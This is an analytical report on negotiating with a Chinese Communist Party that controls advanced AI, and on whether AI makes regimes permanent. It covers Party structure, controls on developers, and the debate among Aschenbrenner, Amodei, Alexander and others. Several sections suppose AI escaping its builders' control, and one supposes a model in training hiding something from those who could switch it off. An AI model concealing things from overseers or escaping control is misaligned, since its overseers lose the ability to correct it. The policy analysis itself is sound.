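# Bargaining with a Chinese Communist Party that controls advanced AI, and whether AI keeps regimes in power

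## The Party, its hold on Chinese AI, and the two questions

The Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. Chinese companies now build AI models that come within months of the best American ones, and the Party has many ways to direct those companies. This raises the question of whether other states and people could make reliable bargains with the Party if it controlled very capable AI. A broader question is whether AI makes governments, especially authoritarian ones, harder to remove. The two questions are linked because if AI made the Party permanent, nobody could correct a bad bargain by waiting for its successor.

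In this report, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" much more loosely, as its name for AI in general.) A regime is the group that holds state power, together with the rules by which it chooses its leaders. Regime durability is how long a regime stays in power. Its usual measure is the annual failure rate, the chance that a regime in power at the start of a year has lost power by the end of it. Lock-in means that nobody can displace a regime or a set of values any longer.

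### How the Party rules

On paper, the Party elects its leaders from the bottom up. A national congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The committee elects the Politburo (24 people in 2022), the Politburo's Standing Committee (seven people) and the general secretary. In practice, the top leaders decide beforehand who will be chosen. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so soldiers answer to the Party and not to the cabinet. The state has its own president (also Xi), premier, cabinet (called the State Council) and ministries, all of which rank below Party bodies.

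In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Patel interviewed the political scientist Victor Shih about how this works day to day. By Shih's account, members of the Standing Committee used to argue as formal equals and sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. Xi has since moved most decisions into "leading small groups", committees of the ministers and vice-premiers concerned with one area of policy. He chairs many of these groups. Almost everyone else in them ranks lower, and nobody debates the chairman. Staff prepare a briefing book with the options, and the one Xi picks effectively becomes law. Politburo members once had some freedom in their own fields, but those who are slow to comply now risk being purged.

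The provinces are a weaker check on the central government than their budgets suggest. Patel pointed out that provincial and local governments do about 85 percent of China's public spending. Shih answered that the centre has collected the most lucrative taxes since a 1994 reform and hands money back with conditions. Land sales gave local governments another source of revenue until the central government choked off the land market in 2022.

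AI falls under the Party's cybersecurity commission, which Xi heads. Shih says Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Standing Committee, runs the commission's daily work. Ding also leads the Central Science and Technology Commission. Shih expected no separate body for advanced AI, because the Party sees it primarily as a security matter and fears that someone, perhaps an insider, could use it to seize power from the Party. A foreign government that wants an agreement on AI therefore needs only Xi's consent and could get it quickly, but it cannot count on a court, a legislature or a colleague to hold him to the agreement later.

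### How the Party controls AI developers

The controls affect several parts of a developer's work, from the chips it trains on to supplying copies of its model to foreign customers. Some are published laws, while others are closed meetings and unpublished instructions.

Chips and computing power come first, because training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022. The Chinese state influences this area mostly through money and planning. It founded a national chip investment fund in 2014 and opened a third round in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, roughly $47 billion. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, guides where large data centres go. The state controls purchases of foreign chips through informal instructions. In September 2025, the internet regulator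 told ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms to stop buying a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported, though no statute forbade the purchase.

Release to the Chinese public is the most formal stage. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, oblige a company that offers a chatbot with any capacity to sway public opinion to register it with that regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and to carry out a security assessment. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power. A technical standard of 2024 turned those phrases into a test:

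- The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90 percent.
- The model has to decline at least 95 percent of a further set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may decline no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model that simply goes quiet on politics fails.

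The measures exempt models that a company builds and uses without offering them to the public. Companies can therefore avoid registering their strongest internal systems, which matter most to any argument about advanced AI.

The Party has members inside companies and sometimes a seat on the board. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and the Company Law obliges firms to make room for that organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, the committee has weaker formal powers, and its influence depends a good deal on who sits on it. Separately, a state-backed investor may buy about 1 percent of a subsidiary and receive more say than a stake of that size would normally give. In 2021, state investors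 took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The contract is ordinary company law, though it is unclear whether the company felt free to decline. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires all organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work.

China tightened travel limits on AI staff during 2026, first by private notice and then by regulation. Since the start of the year, officials have restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. University researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state firms were already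 subject to such limits, as 정 (2026) noted in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. On 15 September 2026, new rules introduced exit bans for people whom the authorities judge a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules give officials a legal ground for stopping someone at the border, but agencies still tell engineers privately whether they need permission to travel and which of their relatives do.

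In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered America's Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Over the following months the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people who knew of the talks. One of them said officials had discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

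On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry then published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice with a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the national list of exports that the state bans or restricts. The technologies concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The Ministry of Commerce took comments until 15 November, but a registration rule applied at once. Until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes into foreign ownership, and it must state who will receive the technology and for what use. A catch-all clause lets the Ministry of Commerce demand registration in any other case it names.

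The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. The ministry's spokesperson explained it in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text from state television. The draft would ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps find software flaws. A company that publishes its technology as open source would automatically get a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through an API, which lets one program call another online. Within a week, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account with ties to state television announced that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

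That leniency limits the Party's control over Chinese AI. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Neither the developer nor the Party can recall the files once they are released, so the Party controls only companies, people and whatever remains unreleased.

### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

By most measures, the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by three to eight months. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that an American model had reached the same score on a common index 93 days earlier. Government testers find wider gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with an American model from the previous December,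 and had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found the October Kimi model level with an American one from June on hacking tasks. Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged the best closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks, for which developers can prepare, and by eight to ten months on private ones. All of these figures compare released products. Laboratories in both countries may hold stronger models in private, and the gap between those could be larger or smaller.

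### Three situations that the debate runs together

People who ask whether one could negotiate with a Party that "has AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly what this report means by advanced AI) may be imagining very different situations.

In one case, the Party has strong AI and its rivals are close. This is the situation in December 2026, with the Americans a little ahead. Negotiation here means ordinary diplomacy between powers that can help and hurt each other. They might agree on limits for military uses, on warnings after accidents, or on trade in chips. Such a deal needs terms that both will accept and verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. In *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Patel asked the China economist Arthur Kroeber about one possible trade. China would get free rein in solar power, electric vehicles and batteries,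 and the United States would dominate AI and semiconductors. Kroeber thought that many people in China would refuse, since they want to dominate all of these industries and believe they can, and that Americans would never accept such a limit themselves. He suggested more Chinese investment in American factories instead, under careful rules. The exchange shows that even near-equals cannot make some bargains, though they may be able to make others.

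Bargaining would be different if the Party had a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Other states could negotiate before or after the Party gained that advantage. They might strike a deal early, while they still have leverage, and hope that it binds the Party afterwards. Even if the deal suited both sides at the time, the Party could later break it and gain by doing so, which bargaining theorists call a commitment problem. If other states waited until the Party had the advantage, they could offer only what it still wanted from them, perhaps willing cooperation or recognition, or appeal to its restraint. Ordinary people in China and elsewhere would be in the same position, with less to offer. An American government or company could also gain a decisive advantage, and on current figures an American one is more likely to gain it first.

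In the remaining case, nobody controls the AI. It acts against the wishes of whoever built or runs it, and they cannot stop it. If this happened to the Party's own system, the Party could sign any agreement but would be unable to carry it out. That leaves cooperating with Beijing beforehand to keep such a system from arising, or trying to bargain with the AI itself, which has little to do with the Party's character or record. China has at least stated a position on cooperation. The spokesperson who explained the October export list also called for talks with other countries on the risk of AI escaping control. Such a call is easy to make, but it does raise the subject.

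Much of the confusion comes from applying evidence about one situation to another. Whether Beijing kept a trade agreement is relevant to dealings among close rivals, but it is weak evidence of how the Party would act if it no longer needed anyone. The boundaries between these situations would also be hard to see at the time. A government might believe it held a decisive advantage when it had in fact lost control of the system that seemed to provide it.

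### How regimes end

The second question also needs breaking down, because losing power can mean different things. A leader can fall while the regime survives. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, senior Party figures arrested his widow and three of her allies, and the Party went on ruling. Much of a country's policy can also survive the fall of its regime. Kroeber told Patel that any successful replacement for the Party would share many of its traits, including its drive for a strong military and for technology made at home.

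Regimes themselves end by a handful of main routes:

- A split or coup among insiders. Portuguese army officers brought down their country's dictatorship in a day in April 1974.
- A mass uprising, as in Iran in 1979. Crowds alone seldom suffice; at some point soldiers or police stop obeying.
- Defeat from abroad, as when Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979.
- A negotiated exit. Poland's communists sat down with the opposition in early 1989 and gave up the premiership that August, though they kept the interior and defence ministries until mid-1990.
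- A failed succession, in which insiders cannot agree on the next leader or the chosen one undoes the system. Francisco Franco groomed Juan Carlos to carry on the Spanish dictatorship, and as king Juan Carlos helped to dismantle it.

Real cases mix these. The Soviet Union's last months included a failed coup, large crowds and a negotiated dissolution.

The routes involve different people, so a tool that blocks one may do nothing about another. Cameras and censorship help control crowds, but they do less against a general with troops in the capital and nothing about a leader's old age. Regimes also survive by co-optation, buying support with money, jobs or favours instead of forcing obedience, and AI could change what they have to offer. AI would make the Party somewhat more durable if it narrowed just one of these routes, while lock-in would require all of them to close and stay closed.

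## The view that a Party with the strongest AI could not be bargained with

Much of this view goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays whose chapter on China is titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, made a related case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace* and has returned to it several times in 2026. Both men would negotiate with Beijing while democracies are ahead, but they fear depending on the Party's goodwill once it has the lead. Their argument can be summarized in four steps, though neither man lists them himself.

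### 1. A decisive advantage removes the need to concede anything

Governments make concessions because the other side can hurt them or withhold something they want. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that leverage. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. If AI did the research, he argues, a century of military progress might take less than a decade, and a lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

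Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard says Amodei asserts this more than he shows it. Drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and a better model supplies none of these by itself. That is a fair objection to the general claim, but it is weaker for China, which has more factories than any other country.

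The view that a Party with the strongest AI could not be bargained with depends on the size of its lead. If its best model were six months ahead of any other, the Party would still want foreign markets, oil and the machines that make advanced chips, and it would have to give something in return. For the view to hold, the lead would also have to last and give the Party an advantage in war.

Even a side with overwhelming superiority can have reasons to stop. In 1991 the US-led coalition ended its ground war against Iraq after 100 hours and left Saddam Hussein in power, partly because Washington did not want to occupy the country and its Arab partners had not joined for that purpose. Aschenbrenner could reply that robot soldiers and police would make occupation easy. Still, a government that can refuse every concession may not want to refuse them all. This step in the argument also applies to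 anyone with such a lead, including an American government, which would be just as free to concede nothing.

### 2. Nobody inside China could hold the Party to a promise

On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, Tomás B. (2025) asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* Several replies compared the checks on power in the two countries. American voters can remove a government, judges can block it, and journalists and nonprofits can expose it. In China the Party controls the courts and the press, and no election can remove it. One commenter expected the world to hear less about early accidents with Chinese AI, citing the Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another argued that the United States would get a couple of chances to change direction before anything became permanent, while China might get none.

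The Party lacks these checks today, whatever AI it has. It is less clear how much such checks protect foreigners. No American court stopped the president from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 or the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Courts and elections mainly protect a country's own citizens. Other states benefit indirectly, because a free press makes a broken promise public and the next government may return to the deal. Another participant answered the point about openness by saying that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are.

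Checks also depend on people who can refuse an order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei observed that autocracies need people to carry out repression, and that most people will only go so far in treating others inhumanely. Machines would not have those limits. He was writing about autocracies, but an elected president with an obedient robot army would also face fewer officers able to refuse. Amodei accepts part of this and names AI companies among those who might abuse such power. The contrast between Washington and Beijing is real now, but a decisive advantage for either would shrink it by weakening American checks too.

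### 3. Xinjiang and Hong Kong show how the Party treats people who cannot stop it

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone. He reasons from its conduct. From 2017 the Party's camps held about a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. The Party tracks phones and faces, collects DNA, and has called families into police stations because a child overseas attended a protest. It had promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, but in June 2020 it imposed a national security law there with sentences of up to life in prison. The next year it cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from half to 20 out of 90.

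The Party did these things while it still had something to lose, which is the strongest part of this evidence. Foreign criticism and American sanctions did not reverse either campaign. With a decisive advantage, the Party would not have to consider even those pressures.

The evidence is a weaker guide to how the Party would treat people it does not claim to rule. The Party regards both places as its own territory and feared separatism or revolt in both. People in Taiwan, which it also claims, have good reason to think these cases could apply to them. The inference is much weaker for Brazil or the United States.

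The Party might also ease repression if it had less to fear. If everybody knew that nobody could overthrow it, and small drones could stop any violence on the spot, officials would have less reason to police opinions. I do not put much weight on this, and neither do most people who raise it, because entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control.

### 4. AI would make the Party's rule permanent, so nobody could correct a bad bargain

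Bad bargains often end when the stronger side falls. In March 1918 Germany made Russia give up Ukraine and the Baltic lands in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and the treaty was void by November because Germany had lost the war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to keep the stronger side from falling, because a robotic army and police programmed to obey one leader would make coups and uprisings impossible, and near-perfect lie detection would expose disloyalty before it spread.

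He says he does not know which values are right, so he wants to keep the means of finding and correcting errors, such as competition and open disagreement. His objection, he says, does not depend on American values being better. He also thinks almost anyone with this much power would find it hard not to crush opposition. By his own account, then, there is a danger that any holder of superintelligence would keep power permanently.

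The Party could become impossible to remove at home while the United States remained its equal. Other states would then have to deal with the Party indefinitely, but it would still need things from them, and they could punish it for breaking its word. A bad bargain would be impossible to fix only if the Party were both permanently in power and far ahead of other states.

All of this assumes that the AI obeys. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. The accusation is only partly fair, because Amodei writes first that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and then that they would threaten democracies even if they kept it. The charge applies more to Aschenbrenner, whose scenario of a permanent dictator requires AI that stays loyal forever.

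### Decent lives, with moral change at an end

In a subtler version of the view, most people might live fairly well under a Party with superintelligence. The standard is roughly utilitarian, adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. The persecution of minorities in this century, however terrible for its victims, would be a small part of a total that includes trillions of future lives. Superintelligence might also run a planned economy without blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's 1958 industrial drive, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. If repression eased as well, average welfare could be fairly high.

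On this account, the greater loss is the moral change that would no longer happen. In recent centuries, many societies came to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to a lesser degree, animals. Few people in 1700 could have predicted these changes. If the best possible future differs from the present as much as the present differs from 1700, a government that locked in its current doctrine would give up most of the future's potential value.

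This argument relies on the belief that moral innovation comes mostly from liberal societies, but the history is more mixed. The Party's own Marriage Law of 1950 banned forced marriage and concubinage and gave women the right to divorce. However, that law followed a revolution, and lock-in would rule out another. Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage, became a democracy and in 2019 was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that the obstacle to moral innovation is one-party rule rather than Chinese culture.

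It is harder to show that a future led by the United States would keep changing. American farms also keep animals in awful conditions on a huge scale. If copies of a few AI systems did most of the thinking in every country, whoever trained them might settle moral questions for everyone, even in countries that hold elections. The comparison also depends on the standard used, since someone who values freedom for its own sake would judge the Party's future much more harshly, even if everyone in it were comfortable.

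A treaty could do little about this loss directly. It can limit weapons or guarantee a border, but it can't include a clause protecting moral ideas that nobody has had yet. The nearest substitute is to ensure that some independent societies survive, because they could keep changing even if China did not. A Party without a decisive advantage might agree to that, perhaps because it had no choice.

### What the authors would do about it

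They all want to keep the best chips out of China. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party catch up. In May 2026 Anthropic said that democracies already lead in computing power and that the task is largely to avoid squandering that lead. People who emphasize the loss of moral progress support the same policy, and add that more people in China should work on AI safety.

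Amodei's wider strategy has shifted since *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Under this plan, the coalition's adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. The Toda Peace Institute objects in *The limits of a coalition of democracies* that risks this large extend beyond a coalition's borders, and it wants the United Nations to take up verification.

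By September 2026 Amodei was calling for AI companies to slow down. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with attention to verification. Until there is such coordination, he wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and China's remote use of data centres abroad.

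In his second essay on the subject, published on 30 November, Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He still thought the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and said it had other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip bills that Amodei backs.

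How much the United States can use its lead to make AI safer depends on how one measures that lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the United States could slow down without losing much, provided that export controls hold.

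Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, protected by much tighter security at its laboratories. It could then use part of that lead to make sure its systems were under control, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point. He dismisses a safety treaty between close rivals. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat could gain little by building more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash programme. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

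Aschenbrenner's offer has the same weakness he sees in trusting the Party, because China would have to rely on the word of a government that no longer needed anything from it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner from the Future of Life Institute, argues that China and Russia would probably attack first if they believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner sees the danger of sabotage and hopes that an early enough offer would prevent it, but the offer has to arrive after China knows it will lose and before it decides to act.

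Chinese reactions to Amodei suggest how such an offer might sound in Beijing. The commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expressed similar distrust in a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared a society in which a few companies held most of the resources and everyone else had only feeble AI.

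## The view that it could be bargained with

People who expect a Party with powerful AI to strike and keep bargains don't all agree with one another, and they don't necessarily think well of the Party. Some think it wants less than Aschenbrenner fears, or that it would have less reason to be cruel once it felt safe. Others think the Party is itself afraid of AI, or that any human government is a better partner than an AI that has escaped human control.

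### Limited aims

The first argument is that the Party wants to stay in power, keep order at home, take Taiwan and enjoy the status of a great power, but does not want to govern anyone else. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears that Americans tend to mix together: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, and that it might only make itself safe from an American attempt to overthrow the Party.

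He finds little basis for the first fear. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. Its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. It spends 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It has settled most of its land borders peacefully, often accepting the smaller part of the disputed territory.

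Panickssery overstates the history, though, when he writes that China has never attacked a country it does not border or tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means. But a Chinese fleet captured a Sri Lankan king around 1411, and Mao's government armed or financed communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and Malaya. China has also built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims there. Even if China's ambitions are "limited", they threaten the 23 million people of Taiwan.

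Arthur Kroeber told Patel that an elected Chinese government might be even more nationalist than the Party, which spends much of its time restraining militaristic opinion online. He expects any successful replacement for the Party to share many of its traits. If he is right, waiting for the Party to fall is not obviously better than dealing with it. He also thinks the Cold War is a poor model for relations with China. The Soviet Union never accounted for more than about 1 percent of American trade, whereas China reached 17 percent at its peak, and American companies have about $600 billion invested in China. He sees no end point to the relationship, which he thinks can only be managed, not won or lost.

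Panickssery himself raises the main objection, which is that a country's aims grow with its power. A European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army. Three years later, it took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. One of his readers added that if China alone had superintelligence, and could take over the world with almost no sacrifice or risk, it obviously would. "Obviously" is too strong, but China has never had that option, so its past restraint is poor evidence of what it would do with it.

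### A ruler with nothing to fear

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a lead in AI is unlikely to be decisive. Nobody "won" electricity or the car in any lasting way, and he expects a two-year lead in AI would usually mean having somewhat better AI. The exception would be a system that improved itself so fast that a six-month lead became a lead of centuries overnight, but he expects humans would lose control of such a system.

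Alexander also considers the case where Xi does control it, and asks why Xi would then put anyone in a camp. He argues that Xi imprisoned Uyghurs because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of such a machine. He adds that there would be so much wealth that fighting over it would seem pointless. His one condition is that the ruler must not be a sadist, and he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet it.

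Entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed in this way. The Kim family has had no serious rival in North Korea since the late 1950s, and its prison camps are still open. One exception is the Soviet Union, where Stalin's successors released most political prisoners in the 1950s while the regime was secure. But all of these rulers had to worry about their own generals and colleagues, so none was as safe as the rulers Alexander describes, and these cases are not quite a test of his claim.

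Victor Shih's account of the Party is a more direct problem for this view. He told Patel that the Party protects its power even when its survival is not at stake. He said it will accept deaths or slower growth to avoid losing some control over banks or giving scientists more independence. He described its reasoning as "if we get to preserve power, we will go ahead and preserve power." If he is right, the Party would not give up control merely because its survival was secure.

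The Party also controls people for reasons other than fear. In 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week and told broadcasters to keep effeminate men off the screen. Neither group threatened the Party's rule. Officials imposed these restrictions because they had a view of how people ought to live, and superintelligence would make such views easier to enforce. Alexander's condition is too weak because a ruler can do great harm without enjoying it.

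### Wants that can be satisfied

Alexander's point about wealth can support a separate argument, which does not require the Party to become kinder. Suppose AI raises the world's yearly output to 1,000 times today's level. If the Party kept 99 percent, it would give up only a hundredth of a fortune it could hardly spend, and everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces now. Current output is roughly $14,000 per person, so an equal split of that one percent would give each person about $140,000 a year.

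In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Tegmark (2024) similarly argues that both countries would gain far more from safe AI than either could by dominating the other. China has about a fifth of the world economy, so taking all the rest would make it five times richer. The growth Tegmark imagines from safe AI would make it a thousand times richer without taking anything.

How much the Party would concede depends on how likely it is to lose a fight and how quickly it comes to value extra wealth less. Suppose it can either share the 1,000 peacefully or fight for all of it, and would keep only the 0.2 it has today if it lost. The table shows how likely defeat must be before sharing is the better choice. The middle column is for a ruler who values every extra unit equally, and the last is for one who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, as people roughly do with income.

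| Share left to others | Values every unit equally | Values every doubling equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 8% |

A ruler of the second kind would leave others one percent to avoid a 1-in-800 chance of losing, and half to avoid a 1-in-10 chance. This is a strong reason to expect deals while the outcome is still uncertain.

But a ruler with a decisive advantage has almost no chance of losing, so caution alone would lead him to offer almost nothing. A little goodwill might still be enough for him to offer one percent, since he would be giving up so little.

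Such a bargain can work only if the ruler doesn't want everything, and some wants have no natural limit. Someone who wants to rank above all others gains nothing from a bigger total. AI also cannot give the Party control of Taiwan while leaving Taiwan independent. A nervous ruler might also worry that one percent of the new economy, at ten times the size of the whole present economy, could pay for a rival army. He might let other people be rich but not independent.

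The commitment problem also remains, because the ruler, or a successor who never agreed to the deal, could later take back the one percent.

### The Party's own fear of AI

A shared interest in limiting AI would be a firmer basis for a bargain than goodwill, and the usual evidence that the Party has such an interest is Shih's interview with Patel. Shih described a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's daily work on cybersecurity and AI. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

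Some people conclude that Beijing might be safer than Washington on this one risk. They argue that a government obsessed with keeping power should see superhuman AI as a threat, much like an invading army, so the Party's desire for power is itself a reason to trust it to slow AI development. They add that China has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington now allows their sale, and that Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI. Both facts have simpler explanations, since Beijing wants its own chip industry and fears unemployment.

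The brakes Shih describes are mostly for controlling speech. His example of an emergency is an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can remove it. The tests that chatbots must pass before release also concern what a model says. In *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, Woo (2025) traces these tests to fear for the Party's position. Someone who can switch off a chatbot may not know that a model still in training is hiding something. The Party could also guard against a usurper armed with AI by keeping powerful AI to itself, without building any less of it.

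Tegmark's argument rests on each government's self-interest, not on the Party's habits. He calls the contest for superintelligence a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control. Each government would therefore restrict such systems, as it already restricts unsafe drugs and aircraft, while using AI tools that it can control. The two governments could then align their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

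Such a bargain would need little trust, because a government that cheated would be building the thing that destroys it. This holds only if each government believes it. If Beijing thinks it can control superintelligence, it has the same incentive to cheat as in an ordinary arms race.

Kroeber suspects that Beijing will think exactly that. He told Patel that he respects Shih's judgement but expects the Party to repeat its bet on the internet. In the 1990s the Party saw that the internet could be dangerous, decided that it could control it, and was right. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China responds similarly, in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), to Tegmark's warning that advanced AI could weaken the Party's hold. She points out that people wrongly predicted the same of the internet. The Party's caution has also varied over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy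 in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a permissive period from 2017, a crackdown from 2020 to 2022, and policy that has since shifted with Beijing's confidence in its technology and the state of its economy.

Recent Chinese statements support both sides. In 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe. In November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one China specialist called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing AI development, and the developer Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next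 model to be "fully self-training". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Beijing has also dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back.

Chinese scientists are often blunter than officials. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* is a transcript of a Capitol Hill panel in spring 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance said there that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe. Xue Lan, who chairs a state expert committee on AI, proposed cooperating on safety standards. Neither man decides policy. In 2024, Brakel thought the cautious camp was ahead in Beijing. He cited a letter of praise from Xi to the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. But he also named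 the science minister, Yin Hejun, among those resisting restraint.

Even if China's leaders were willing to stop, they might learn of a danger too late. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who saw an AI behaving strangely would have to report it privately to superiors, some of whom had promised success to their own superiors. No official would want to be blamed for losing China's lead, and the leadership's willingness to stop would be of little use if the people who had to halt the work were afraid to do so.

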